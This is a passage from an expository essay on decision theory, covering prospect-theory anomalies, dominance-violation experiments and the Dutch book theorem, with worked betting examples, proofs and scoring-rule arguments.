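| A | 18% chance of $100 | 0.424 × 100 = 42.4 |
| B | 9% chance of $100 and 9% chance of $90 | 0.3 × 190 = 57 |
| C | 1% chance of $500 | 0.1 × 500 = 50 |

The agent's scores make it prefer C to A and B to C. But when offered A and B together, it sees that A is better, discards B and takes A. If it will pay a cent for each swap it prefers, somebody can lead it from A to C to B and back to A, leaving it with its original ticket and three cents less. Without the editing rule, it would have stopped at B. The economist John Quiggin called this kind of cycle an undesirable result, and it was part of his reason for developing rank-dependent weights in 1982. Editing also makes the theory vaguer,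 since the outcome can depend on the order in which the rules are applied.

The circle may be a strength of prospect theory as a description of people. In an experiment published in 1999, Starmer looked for the kind of circle that the theory predicts and found it. He argues that economists should judge a descriptive theory by the evidence, not by whether the behavior it describes is sensible. Kahneman and Tversky never defended the behavior as sensible. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, quotes their 1979 warning that such departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences".

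### What people do when somebody splits a branch

Tversky and Kahneman tested the role of noticing in a 1986 experiment that Starmer describes. People chose between two boxes of marbles, knowing that the color of a marble drawn at random would decide what they won or lost.

| Color | Share of marbles | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| Red | 6% | win $45 | win $45 |
| Green | 1% | win $30 | win $45 |
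| Blue | 1% | lose $15 | lose $10 |
| Yellow | 2% | lose $15 | lose $15 |

Box B is at least as good for every color, and all 88 people chose it. Tversky and Kahneman then merged branches with equal payoffs. In the new box A, 3% of the marbles were yellow and lost $15. In the new box B, 7% were red and won $45, while the 1% that lost $10 were now green. The chances of each payoff did not change, but 58% of people now chose the worse box.

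Merging also changed what the colors meant. Somebody who compares the new boxes color by color sees that green wins $30 in one and loses $10 in the other, while white, red and yellow have the same outcomes in both, so the worse box looks better. The result shows how much depends on presentation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, also point out that 58% of the 124 people who saw the merged version is not reliably more than half.

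Birnbaum and Navarrete constructed their gambles without using colors. They started with a gamble that pays $12 with a 10% chance and $96 with a 90% chance. To make a better gamble, they split the $12 branch in half and raised the prize on one half to $14. To make a worse one, they split a 5% chance off the $96 branch and lowered its prize to $90. One can assign each new gamble's prizes to 100 numbered tickets so that the better gamble pays at least as much as the worse one on every ticket. However, the worse gamble has two branches with large prizes, while the better one has only one.

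They gave 100 undergraduates a booklet of 134 choices, with four pairs of this kind scattered among them.

| Better gamble | Worse gamble | Chose the worse |
|---|---|---|
| 5% $12, 5% $14, 90% $96 | 10% $12, 5% $90, 85% $96 | 73% |
| 6% $3, 6% $5, 88% $97 | 12% $3, 4% $92, 84% $97 | 61% |
| 2% $6, 3% $8, 95% $99 | 5% $6, 3% $91, 92% $99 | 73% |
| 1% $4, 1% $7, 98% $95 | 2% $4, 2% $89, 96% $95 | 73% |

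Across the four choices, an average of 70% of the students chose the worse gamble. Carelessness doesn't explain this. If everyone had guessed, about 6 of the 100 students would have chosen the worse gamble all four times, but 41 did. The same students also chose wrong only 4% of the time in 12 other choices where one gamble was plainly better. When asked how much they would pay to get the gamble they preferred instead of the other, they valued the worse gambles almost $8 higher on average, although the better gambles paid 15 to 40 cents more on average.

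Three assumptions together guarantee the right choice here: that preferences don't form cycles, that raising one payoff improves a gamble, and that splitting a branch into parts with equal payoffs changes nothing. Most of the students must have violated at least one of them. The plain choices suggest that they accepted the second, and Birnbaum and Navarrete attribute the mistake to violations of the third. Weighting each branch separately would produce the same mistake. With φ(p) = √p, the worse gamble in the first pair scores 112.4 and the better one 96.9.

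Birnbaum and Navarrete prefer a different explanation, in which people average the payoffs using weights that total one. Branches with lower payoffs get a larger share, and doubling a branch's probability less than doubles its weight. Before the experiment, they used numbers from an earlier study to calculate the model's values for the first pair, which were $63.23 for the worse gamble and $56.99 for the better one. The 1992 version of prospect theory, which uses rank-dependent weights, gives the better gamble a slightly higher value, $70.27 against $69.73, so it wrongly predicts that most of these students would avoid the dominated gamble.

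Other experiments split branches without changing any payoff. An option that pays y if an event happens can seem better when its description divides that event into two and lists y for each. Starmer compares this to a marketing trick in which a car sounds more attractive if the seller replaces "good performance" with a list covering acceleration, cornering and braking. He considers the evidence for such *event-splitting effects* clear, and no economic theory at the time could account for them together with the other anomalies he reviews.

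Later researchers disagree about what causes them. Mononen cites a 2020 study in which Bernheim and Sprenger found that people's evaluation of an outcome doesn't depend on its rank, and recommended that any unified theory include a strong event-splitting effect. Mononen's theorem connects these two points by showing that an agent that judges prizes separately and doesn't maximise expected utility must show a jump when a prize splits. But a 2018 review by Birnbaum reports experiments in which people fail to ignore a prize that two gambles share, so the finding about rank is in dispute.

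### The dispute over complexity

All of these explanations treat the weights as part of how people respond to risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, argues that much of the behavior has little to do with risk. He asked people to value ordinary lotteries, such as a 90% chance of $25, and what he calls deterministic mirrors. The mirror of that lottery is described with the same list of amounts and proportions, but it pays 90% of $25, or $22.50, for certain, so finding its value takes only arithmetic.

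People valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. They seemed to overweight small proportions and underweight large ones, and those who did this most with mirrors also tended to do it most with lotteries. If Oprea is right, a weighting function fitted to people's choices largely reflects how they simplify a calculation they find hard, and we can learn little from it about how they feel about chance.

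Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed his data and blamed confusing instructions. Three quarters of the participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions, and mistakes were more common for mirrors (67.5%) than for lotteries (38.8%). The participants who made mistakes ranked worse options above better ones 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Among the quarter who made no mistakes, the typical valuation of a mirror was the amount it paid.

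In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that this last result depends on using the median, which he considers a poor summary of how the answers are distributed. He found that the mean valuations of mirrors in the same error-free group still show the pattern. In *Reply to Data Colada*, a shorter response to a blog post about the critique, he also denied wanting to replace prospect theory with complexity. He wrote that the theory has always been descriptive and that researchers have long been ambivalent about what it describes.

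In a 2025 comment, Wakker accepts that riskless choices can show the same distortions, but argues that this supports Kahneman and Tversky's theory. They based it on general features of perception, such as the way a change in brightness or temperature seems smaller the further it is from what one is used to. Wakker still expects better-designed experiments to find the distortions in mirrors. A first attempt by George Wu, one of Oprea's critics, did not find them, and its title attributes the earlier result to unclear instructions.

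*A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) keeps the stated probabilities as weights but subtracts a penalty for complexity. An option's score is its expected utility minus λC, where C measures how complex the option is and λ measures how much the agent dislikes complexity. This penalty can change a choice even though the weights are additive. If dollars count as utility, the coin toss between $100 and $90 has an expected utility of 95, so an agent that penalises it by more than 5 will prefer a certain $90 with no penalty. However, a penalty that only counted branches would not explain Birnbaum and Navarrete's results, because both gambles in each of their pairs have three branches.

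## Testing a full list of betting prices for a guaranteed loss

The checks so far test one rule at a time, but the parts of a list of weights can each be consistent when the whole list is not. Suppose exactly one of three runners, A, B and C, will win a race, and an agent gives a weight of 0.5 to each of "A or B wins", "B or C wins" and "A or C wins". Any two of these weights are consistent. For instance, the first two are correct if A and C each have a probability of 0.5 and B has a probability of 0. But no probabilities fit all three weights. Each runner appears in two of the events, so the weights should total 2 rather than 1.5.

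Finding faults like this requires testing the whole list of weights together. The usual test treats the weights as prices for bets and checks whether any combination of those bets is certain to lose.

### Tickets at one price

A *ticket* on an event pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The agent names one price for the ticket on each event. A bettor then decides how many tickets to buy from the agent or sell to it at that price. The number of tickets is the *stake*, and a negative stake means the bettor sells. With a stake of S at price q, the bettor gains S(1 − q) if the event happens and loses qS if it doesn't.

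Suppose the agent's utility is the amount of money it has. A ticket on an event with weight w then scores w × 1, so the agent should be equally happy with the ticket and with w in cash, and w is its price. Real prices can misstate an agent's weights for several reasons, but we can ignore those for now. (Cash counts at face value here, like the apple in hand in the apple trades, so the weights on a full set of branches must total one.)

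In the race, the bettor buys all three tickets for 1.5. Whoever wins, two of the tickets pay out a total of 2, so the bettor gains 0.5 and the agent loses 0.5. This is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable at its own prices but that together lose it money whatever happens. Sherman Lehman, in *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955), took the name from professional bookmakers, who have to avoid such books for practical reasons.

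### A recipe for each broken rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how to exploit an agent whose prices break any of the three basic rules of probability.

If a ticket's price is negative, the bettor buys the ticket. At a price of −0.1, the agent pays the bettor 0.1 to take it, and then pays another 1 if the event happens.

If the agent prices a certainty at anything other than 1, the bettor can guarantee a profit by buying when the price is too low and selling when it is too high. An agent that sells a ticket on a certainty for 0.9 must pay out 1, so it loses 0.1. An agent that prices heads at 0.6 and tails at 0.7 has priced a certainty too high, because the two tickets together always pay exactly 1. The bettor sells it both tickets for 1.3, and the agent loses 0.3.

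The third rule is additivity. Let A be "rain before noon" and B be "rain, but only after noon". The agent prices each at 0.3, but prices "A or B", which is simply rain, at 0.5. The bettor sells the agent a ticket on A and a ticket on B, and buys the ticket on "A or B" from it. The agent's gains and losses are:

| What happens | Ticket on A, bought at 0.3 | Ticket on B, bought at 0.3 | Ticket on "A or B", sold at 0.5 | Total |
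|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| B | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Neither | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

The payouts cancel in every row, because the agent receives 1 on its own tickets exactly when it owes 1 on the bettor's. Only the difference in price, P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B), remains. If P(A or B) is greater than P(A) + P(B), the bettor reverses all three bets.

The same cancellation works when A and B can both happen. Negri (2018), in *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability*, uses four tickets. Tickets on "A or B" and "A and B" together always pay the same as separate tickets on A and on B, so the two pairs must have the same total price.

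Each of these recipes works only if the agent has priced the events that the recipe uses. None applies directly to the race, because the agent never priced A, B or C separately and no two of its three events exclude each other. Checking the three rules is enough if an agent prices every event that can be built from the branches. If it prices only some of them, we have to check whether any probabilities agree with all the prices it gave.

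### The theorem and a geometric proof

The Dutch book theorem says that if no probabilities fit an agent's prices, some finite set of bets at those prices loses the agent money whatever happens. De Finetti proved a version in 1931. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) describes his set-up, in which a bookmaker quotes prices and accepts bets in both directions. De Finetti called prices *coherent* if nobody can combine bets at those prices into a sure gain. The blog post *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* gives a proof, also originating with de Finetti, that needs only a little geometry.

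The agent's n prices form a list p = (p₁, p₂, …, pₙ), which is a point in n-dimensional space. Each branch has a list of truth values, with a 1 for every event that happens in that branch and a 0 for every event that doesn't. For the coin, with events "heads" and "tails", the prices are the point (0.6, 0.7), and the truth-value lists are (1, 0) if it lands heads and (0, 1) if it lands tails.

The prices fit some probabilities exactly when p is a weighted average of the truth-value lists, with non-negative weights that total one. An event's probability is the total probability of the branches in which it happens, and averaging the event's 1s and 0s, weighted by the branch probabilities, gives the same total. For the coin, the possible averages form the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The point (0.6, 0.7) lies above that line, so no probabilities fit those prices. With three or more events,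 the averages can fill a flat shape or a solid whose corners are truth-value lists.

Now suppose that p isn't one of these averages, and let c be the average nearest to it. The bettor chooses the stakes c − p, buying cᵢ − pᵢ tickets on each event i and selling when that number is negative. In a branch with truth-value list v, the bettor's gain is

(c − p)·(v − p) = (c − p)·(v − c) + |c − p|².

The dot means "multiply entry by entry and add", and |c − p|² is the squared distance between c and p. The first term on the right is never negative. If it were, moving a short way from c towards v would bring us closer to p. Every point on that path is also an average, and c is the nearest average to p, so this is impossible. The bettor therefore gains at least |c − p|², a positive amount, in every branch.

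For the coin, the nearest average is (0.45, 0.55), and both stakes are −0.15. So the bettor sells the agent 0.15 of a ticket on each side, collects 0.15 × 1.3 = 0.195, and pays out 0.15 however the coin lands. The bettor gains 0.045, which equals 0.15² + 0.15².

*Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) credits de Finetti with the geometric insight that a price list allows a sure loss if and only if a flat surface separates it from all the truth-value lists. The stakes that produce the loss form a vector perpendicular to that surface.

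### A linear program that finds the largest guaranteed gain

With dozens of events, nobody can find the nearest average by looking. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, who use the theorem to test forecasts made by AI systems, let a computer search for the stakes. Call the bettor's stakes b₁, …, bₙ and its guaranteed gain g. The problem is to make g as large as possible while meeting two conditions:

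- in every branch, b₁(v₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(vₙ − pₙ) is at least g, where v is the truth-value list of that branch;
- the sizes of the stakes, |b₁| + … + |bₙ|, total at most 1.

This is a *linear program* because nothing in it multiplies one unknown by another, and standard software solves such problems quickly. Splitting each stake into an amount bought and an amount sold takes care of the absolute values. The largest g is zero if the prices are coherent and positive if they aren't.

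Without the second condition, there would be no largest gain, because anyone who can win 0.1 for certain can win 100 by multiplying every stake by a thousand. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) leaves the stakes uncapped for this purpose and treats a Dutch book as either present or absent.

A small case can be worked by hand. Suppose an agent prices three exclusive branches that cover every possibility at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3.

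1. The truth-value lists are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).
2. The stakes cost the bettor 0.5b₁ + 0.3b₂ + 0.3b₃ in total, and exactly one of them pays out. The gains in the three branches are therefore b₁, b₂ and b₃, each minus that cost.
3. Equal stakes give the same gain everywhere. If each stake is b, the gain is b − 1.1b = −0.1b. This is positive only if b is negative, so the bettor should sell. The cap allows b = −1/3, and the gain is 1/30, or about 0.033.
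4. To see that no other stakes do better, lower each price by 1/30. The results, 0.467, 0.267 and 0.267 to three places, total one. Average the bettor's gains over the branches with these numbers as weights. The average comes to −(b₁ + b₂ + b₃)/30, which is at most 1/30 because of the cap. A gain that the bettor gets in every branch can't be larger than the average gain, so 1/30 is the maximum.

Selling one whole ticket on each branch brings in 1.1 and costs 1, for a gain of 0.1.

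The fourth step holds in general. Andrews and Sarkar prove that if the size of a change is the largest move in any single price, the largest guaranteed gain equals the smallest change that would make the prices coherent. In the race, all three prices must rise from 1/2 to 2/3, so the gain is 1/6, and those prices are worse by this measure.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, instead caps each stake separately. If each stake can be at most 1, the largest guaranteed gain equals the smallest total change in the prices that would make them coherent, a measure Kato traces to De Bona and Finger (2015). For prices of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, that total is 0.1. An agent's measured incoherence therefore depends on how the stakes are limited.

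The program needs one condition per branch, and the number of branches can grow quickly. Ten logically unrelated events give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) shows that testing a list of prices for coherence is the same task as probabilistic satisfiability, the problem in logic of deciding whether any probabilities meet a given list of requirements.

Adding events to the list can reveal new faults but can't remove old ones, so an agent that passes on a short list may fail on a longer one. However, de Finetti proved that an agent with coherent prices for some events can always add coherent prices for more. Prices that pass can still be bad. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's prices are all 0 or 1, and they are coherent.

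### Why the argument needs a converse

As the philosopher Alan Hájek has stressed, the Dutch book theorem would be a poor reason to use probabilities if agents that used them could also face a guaranteed loss. The *converse* theorem rules out such a loss for finite sets of bets. John Kemeny, in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), and Lehman proved this theorem independently, though Lehman thought de Finetti's work essentially contained it.

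If p is coherent, it is an average of the truth-value lists under some probabilities. For any stakes b, the bettor's average gain under the same probabilities is b·(p − p) = 0, because the truth-value lists average to p. A gain in every branch would make this average positive, so no choice of stakes guarantees the bettor a gain.

A coherent agent can still make a bet that it might lose and can't win. If it prices a ticket on a possible event at 0, the bettor can take the ticket for free, and the agent loses if the event happens. This is another form of the tie caused by a branch with zero weight. Negri uses the term *weak Dutch book* for a set of bets on which the agent at best breaks even and loses in some branch. Ruling these out requires an extra axiom that forbids a price of 0 for anything that can happen. Kemeny called this axiom "highly controversial". *The Mathematics of Dutch Book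 Arguments* states the converse as if it also covered weak Dutch books, which is a mistake when a possible branch has probability zero.

The converse also depends on what counts as a branch. Suppose an agent doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof and sells tickets on it at 0.9. It will lose 0.1 on each ticket in every possible world. However, the agent's list of branches includes one where the theorem is false, and its prices may be coherent on that list. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests counting a loss as sure only if it happens in every world that is possible as far as the agent knows. That seems the right reading here, because a bettor who wins by knowing more mathematics hasn't shown that the agent's weights are inconsistent with each other.

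Hájek raised another difficulty, which he called the Czech book. Any set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side guarantees a gain to the other, so incoherence seems to be an opportunity as well as a danger. If the bettor buys both tickets on the coin at 0.6 and 0.7, the agent with the incoherent prices makes 0.3 for certain. Hájek solves this by assuming that an agent accepts bets that look favorable to it as well as bets that look fair. An agent that prices heads and tails at 0.5 each will then buy both tickets at 0.4 and make a sure gain of 0.2. Coherent agents can therefore take sure gains too, but only incoherent ones will accept bets that add up to a sure loss.

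### Prices that depend on news

An agent often needs weights for what it will think after learning something. The price of a *conditional ticket* on "B if A" gives such a weight. The buyer pays the price up front and gets it back if A doesn't happen. If A happens, the bet stands, and the ticket pays 1 if B happens too.

Yudkowsky gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. An agent prices a ticket on A at 0.6, a conditional ticket on "B if A" at 0.7 and a ticket on "A and B" at 0.2. The last price looks too low, so the bettor buys ten of those tickets and sells the agent ten of each of the others. The bettor's receipts and payments, in dollars, are:

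| What happens | Ten on A, sold | Ten on "B if A", sold | Ten on "A and B", bought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not A | +6 | 0 | −2 | +4 |
| A without B | +6 − 10 | +7 | −2 | +1 |
| A and B | +6 − 10 | +7 − 10 | −2 + 10 | +1 |

The bettor gains 4, 1 or 1, and the agent loses the same amount.

Yudkowsky leaves the general rule as an exercise. One way to find it is to look for stakes that give the bettor the same gain in every branch. Let the three prices be x for A, y for "B if A" and z for "A and B". The bettor buys one ticket on "A and B", sells one conditional ticket and sells y tickets on A.

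- If A doesn't happen, the bettor keeps the xy it received for the tickets on A and has paid z. The gain is xy − z.
- If A happens without B, the bettor also pays out y on the tickets on A, but collects y for the conditional ticket. The gain is still xy − z.
- If both happen, the bettor also pays 1 on the conditional ticket and receives 1 on the ticket it bought. The gain is again xy − z.

If z is less than xy, the bettor makes a sure gain, and if z is more than xy, reversing all the bets makes one. The agent is safe only if z = xy, or

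P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A).

With Yudkowsky's prices, xy is 0.42, so selling seven tickets on A instead of ten gains 10 × (0.42 − 0.2) = 2.20 in every branch.

When the rule holds and the prices lie between 0 and 1, there is no Dutch book on these three tickets. If "not A" has probability 1 − x, "A without B" has probability x(1 − y), and "A and B" has probability xy, then the average gain from each ticket is zero, as in the proof of the converse. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) proves both directions.

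The agent sets all these prices before it learns anything, and nothing so far requires it to price B at y after learning that A has happened. David Lewis devised an argument for that requirement, which Paul Teller first published in 1973. Suppose the agent prices A at 0.6 and "B if A" at 0.7, but plans to price B at 0.5 after learning A. The bettor sells the agent the conditional ticket for 0.7 and 0.2 of a ticket on A for 0.12. If A happens, the bettor buys a ticket on B from the agent for 0.5, which cancels the conditional bet and leaves a profit of 0.2. That profit covers the 0.2 the bettor owes on A, so the bettor keeps the 0.12. If A doesn't happen, the bettor refunds the 0.7 and still keeps the 0.12.

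The guaranteed loss can be a large share of the agent's wealth. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) compares an agent's current prices with the average of the prices it expects to have after hearing some news. If D is the largest gap for any event, a bettor can take at most D/(1 + D) of the agent's starting wealth for certain. An agent that prices rain on Saturday at 0.7, but expects to price it at 0.5 on average after tomorrow's forecast, has a gap of 0.2 and can lose a sixth of its wealth.

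The argument applies to fewer cases than the arguments about prices at a single time. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bettor must know in advance how the agent will change its prices, so the argument does not apply to an agent with no fixed plan. The possible pieces of news must also exclude one another. J. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that if they overlap, a bettor can exploit even an agent that follows the product rule.

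Sometimes an agent should expect its betting prices to change in a way that would cost it money. William Talbott's example is a woman who ate spaghetti last night. She is almost certain of it today, but in a year she will have forgotten and will put the chance at about 0.1, because she eats spaghetti one night in ten. A bettor could profit from this change, but it would be silly for her to become less sure today because of it.

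### Two ways to repair 0.6 and 0.7

The betting test shows that an agent's prices are faulty, but it doesn't determine what they should be instead. For the coin, there are two obvious repairs. Dividing each price by the total, 1.3, gives 0.46 for heads and 0.54 for tails. Moving to the nearest coherent pair takes 0.15 off each price and gives 0.45 and 0.55.

One way to compare them is by squared error, which is the squared difference between each event's price and its truth value, added up over all the events. If the coin lands heads, the original prices have an error of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.7)² = 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.65.

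| Prices for heads and tails | Error if heads | Error if tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.650 | 0.450 |
| 0.46 and 0.54 (divided by the total) | 0.580 | 0.426 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 (nearest pair) | 0.605 | 0.405 |

Both repairs have a smaller error than the original prices whichever way the coin lands. So does every coherent pair with a heads price between about 0.43 and 0.47. Prices of 0.5 and 0.5 don't, even if the coin is fair, because their error is 0.5 for either outcome and the original prices have a smaller error on tails.

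The two repairs preserve different things. Dividing by the total keeps the ratio between the weights, and with it the agent's choices over any one list of branches. However, this repair doesn't always reduce the error. Prices of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.82 and 0.18, and if the coin lands heads the error rises from 0.05 to 0.066. Moving to the nearest pair changes the ratio, and with it some of the agent's choices, but it reduces the squared error in every branch whenever the original prices were incoherent. This follows from the geometry of the Dutch book theorem. The nearest coherent point c is closer than p to every truth-value list, because

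|v − p|² = |v − c|² + |c − p|² + 2(c − p)·(v − c),

and the last term is never negative. For the coin, the improvement is 0.045 on both sides.

### The accuracy argument

De Finetti proved in 1974 that this holds for any finite list of events. An incoherent list always has a coherent rival with a smaller squared error in every branch, and a coherent list never has such a rival. This is a reason to prefer probabilities even when no betting is involved. The philosopher James Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), argued that the Dutch book argument is too practical to show what is wrong with incoherent beliefs as beliefs. On his account, a degree of belief is more accurate the closer it is to 1 when the claim is true and to 0 when it is false, and an agent should not keep a set of beliefs if another set is sure to be more accurate.

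The argument depends on how one measures accuracy. If we add up the absolute differences instead of their squares, prices of 0.6 on heads and 0.7 on tails have an error of 1.1 if the coin lands heads and 0.9 if it lands tails. These errors total 2, as they do for every coherent pair. No coherent pair can therefore have a smaller error in both cases, so the argument against 0.6 and 0.7 fails.

Defenders can reject plain differences because they can encourage exaggeration. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, consider somebody who thinks an event has a probability of 0.6. If the penalty is the plain difference, she expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and only 0.47 for reporting 0.65. With squared error, she expects 0.24 for the honest report and 0.2425 for the exaggerated one. Under a *proper* scoring rule, the honest report always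 has the lowest expected penalty. Predd and colleagues prove that de Finetti's result holds for every continuous proper rule, as long as the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate events.

In their example, event E can only happen if F also happens. A forecast of 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F is incoherent, since E can't be likelier than F. A forecast of 0.6 and 0.9 has a smaller squared error in all three possible cases:

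| What happens | 0.6 for E, 0.9 for F | 0.95 for E, 0.55 for F |
|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.17 | 0.205 |
| F without E | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| Neither | 1.17 | 1.205 |

A skeptic can still object that "proper" is defined by averaging penalties with probabilities, which is the practice under dispute. The argument also works only if the agent uses its weights as estimates of what is true. If the agent only multiplies utilities by them, their distance from the truth is not obviously a fault, and any case against them has to be based on the agent's choices.

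### Infinitely many branches

All the proofs above use finitely many bets. Suppose a machine will pick a whole number, an agent thinks every number is equally likely, and a ticket on a number pays 1 if the machine picks it. The agent can't give every ticket the same positive price, because enough tickets would together cost more than 1, and at most one can pay. So it prices every ticket at 0. No finite set of bets at these prices guarantees the agent a loss, but a bettor who took a free ticket on every number would be certain to win 1 from it.

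Ruling out these prices takes *countable additivity*, which extends additivity to an event split into an infinite sequence of parts. De Finetti rejected it as a requirement. Regazzini (2012) recounts in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* that de Finetti wanted people to prove the properties of probability from the word's meaning instead of assuming them. With infinitely many bets, even defining the bettor's gain requires extra conditions that have nothing to do with that meaning.

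The result of the test depends on the conditions placed on the bets. In *Coherence of countably many bets*, Stern and Kadane (2013) assume that the agent prices every event that can be built from a basic list in finitely many steps. If the total price of the bets must not depend on their order, and the bettor's balance must be definite in every branch, the agent avoids a sure loss exactly when its prices are countably additive. If the total price only has to converge in one particular order, the test becomes too strict, and even the standard probabilities for a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 fail it. The accuracy argument doesn't settle the matter either. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) explains that the betting test and the accuracy test agree on finite lists but can disagree on infinite ones.

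## Finding an agent's weights, and when its prices mislead

The betting test checks an agent's prices, which don't always equal its weights. If an agent's prices for heads and tails total 0.76, its weights may be faulty, or it may have sound weights and some other reason to bid low. To tell which, we need to know how to find a weight and what each method assumes.

### Prices, urns and Ramsey's gambles

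The simplest way to find an agent's weights is to ask it for a price. Skyrms describes de Finetti's version in *Coherence*. The agent says how many pounds of gold it would give for a contract that pays one pound of gold if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and that number is its weight on the event. The method assumes that each pound of gold is worth as much to the agent as the one before, that gold is worth the same whether or not the event happens, and that the contract pays promptly.

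It also assumes something about the weights. An agent that buys a ticket on heads at price q gains 1 − q on heads and loses q on tails. If it multiplies the gain and the loss by its weights, the bet breaks even when w(heads) × (1 − q) = w(tails) × q, so

q = w(heads) / (w(heads) + w(tails)).

With weights of 0.6 and 0.7, this agent prices heads at 0.46 and tails at 0.54. Its prices total one although its weights total 1.3, because it scores everything on one list of branches, like the agent that spread the apple in its hand over heads and tails. The price equals the weight only if the weights on an event and its opposite total one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Brian Hedden with pointing out that the usual link between weights and fair prices therefore assumes part of what the Dutch book argument is meant to prove. Weights that break additivity can still cause trouble. For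 example, if an agent gives each of three runners a weight of 0.4 to win and 0.6 to lose, its three prices are 0.4 each and total 1.2.

Another method uses an urn of 100 balls, some of them black. The agent chooses between a ticket that pays a prize if it rains tomorrow and a ticket that pays the same prize if a ball drawn at random is black. We change the number of black balls until the agent doesn't care which ticket it gets. If that happens at 30, its weight on rain is 0.3. Because both tickets offer the same prize, this result doesn't depend on how the agent's utility rises with money.

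The urn method assumes that the agent's weight on drawing a black ball equals the stated proportion of black balls. An agent that weights branches by φ(p) = √p gives drawing a black ball a weight of 0.55 when 30 of the 100 balls are black. If it distorts its opinion about rain in the same way, it will still match rain to 30 balls, so the method will not reveal the distortion.

Ramsey's method doesn't need an urn or any stated chances. It builds up the measurements from the agent's choices among gambles.

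1. Find two branches with equal weights. Pick a matter that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as how a coin lands. (Ramsey called such a matter *ethically neutral*.) Offer a good prize on heads and a poor one on tails, or the same prizes the other way round. If the agent is indifferent, then w(heads)·u(good) + w(tails)·u(poor) = w(heads)·u(poor) + w(tails)·u(good). This rearranges to (w(heads) − w(tails)) × (u(good) − u(poor)) = 0, so the two weights are equal.
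2. Use the coin to measure utility. Suppose the agent is indifferent between ending up with $200 on heads and $50 on tails, and ending up with $100 either way. The equal weights cancel, which leaves u(200) − u(100) = u(100) − u(50). We can set u(50) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(200) = 2. MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, derive the same rule for any four outcomes.
3. Use the utilities to find other weights. Suppose the agent is indifferent between having $100 for certain and having $200 if it rains and $50 if it doesn't. If w is its weight on rain, then 2w + 0 × (1 − w) = 1, so w is 1/2.

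Anyone who used dollars as utilities in the last step would have found a weight of (100 − 50)/(200 − 50) = 1/3.

The last step counts the certain $100 as worth exactly $100, so it assumes that the weights on rain and no rain add up to one. Ramsey also needs the agent to have preferences about every combination of outcomes and branches, including some that make little sense, such as "a dry walk without an umbrella if it rains". Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, acknowledges the problem of gambles that conflict with how we think the world works, but still considers Ramsey's theory at least as good as its rivals at explaining why the resulting numbers measure belief.

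### When each further dollar is worth less

Suppose an agent has $100 and *logarithmic* utility, which means that its utility rises by the same amount every time its wealth doubles. It gives each side of a coin a weight of one half. Someone offers it a ticket that pays $100 on heads. If it pays q, it will have 200 − q on heads and 100 − q on tails. The highest price it will pay satisfies

½ log(200 − q) + ½ log(100 − q) = log 100,

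which is the same as (200 − q)(100 − q) = 10,000. The solution is $38.20. The agent will pay the same for a ticket on tails, so its prices per dollar of prize total 0.76 although its weights total one.

A bettor can't exploit this total by buying both tickets from the agent for $76.40 and collecting $100, because the agent won't sell a ticket for $38.20. If the agent sells the heads ticket for s dollars, it will have s if the coin lands heads and 100 + s if it lands tails. The lowest s that leaves the agent no worse off is $61.80.

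Smaller stakes bring the prices closer to the weights:

| Ticket pays | Most the agent will pay | Least it will sell for | Buying prices for both sides, per dollar of prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $38.20 | $61.80 | 0.76 |
| $10 | $4.88 | $5.12 | 0.975 |
| $1 | $0.499 | $0.501 | 0.998 |

De Finetti recommended limiting the stakes for this reason. Stakes can also be too small, because people won't think hard about a bet worth a few cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Ramsey on our "reluctance to bother with trifles".

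Another remedy is to use raffle tickets as the stakes. Suppose a raffle has 1,000 tickets, one of which wins $100. Each ticket the agent holds adds the same 0.001 chance of winning, so each adds the same utility. The agent will trade at most 500 tickets for a bet that returns 1,000 tickets on heads, which correctly implies that its weight on heads is one half. Like the urn method, this assumes that the agent weights the raffle by its stated chances.

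Philosophers often avoid the problem by imagining bets with payoffs in utility. But as Hájek notes in his survey of Dutch book arguments, utility is usually defined through a theorem like Ramsey's or Savage's, which also yields probabilities. Anyone who accepts that theorem already has an argument for probabilities and doesn't need the bets.

### When the prize is worth more in one branch

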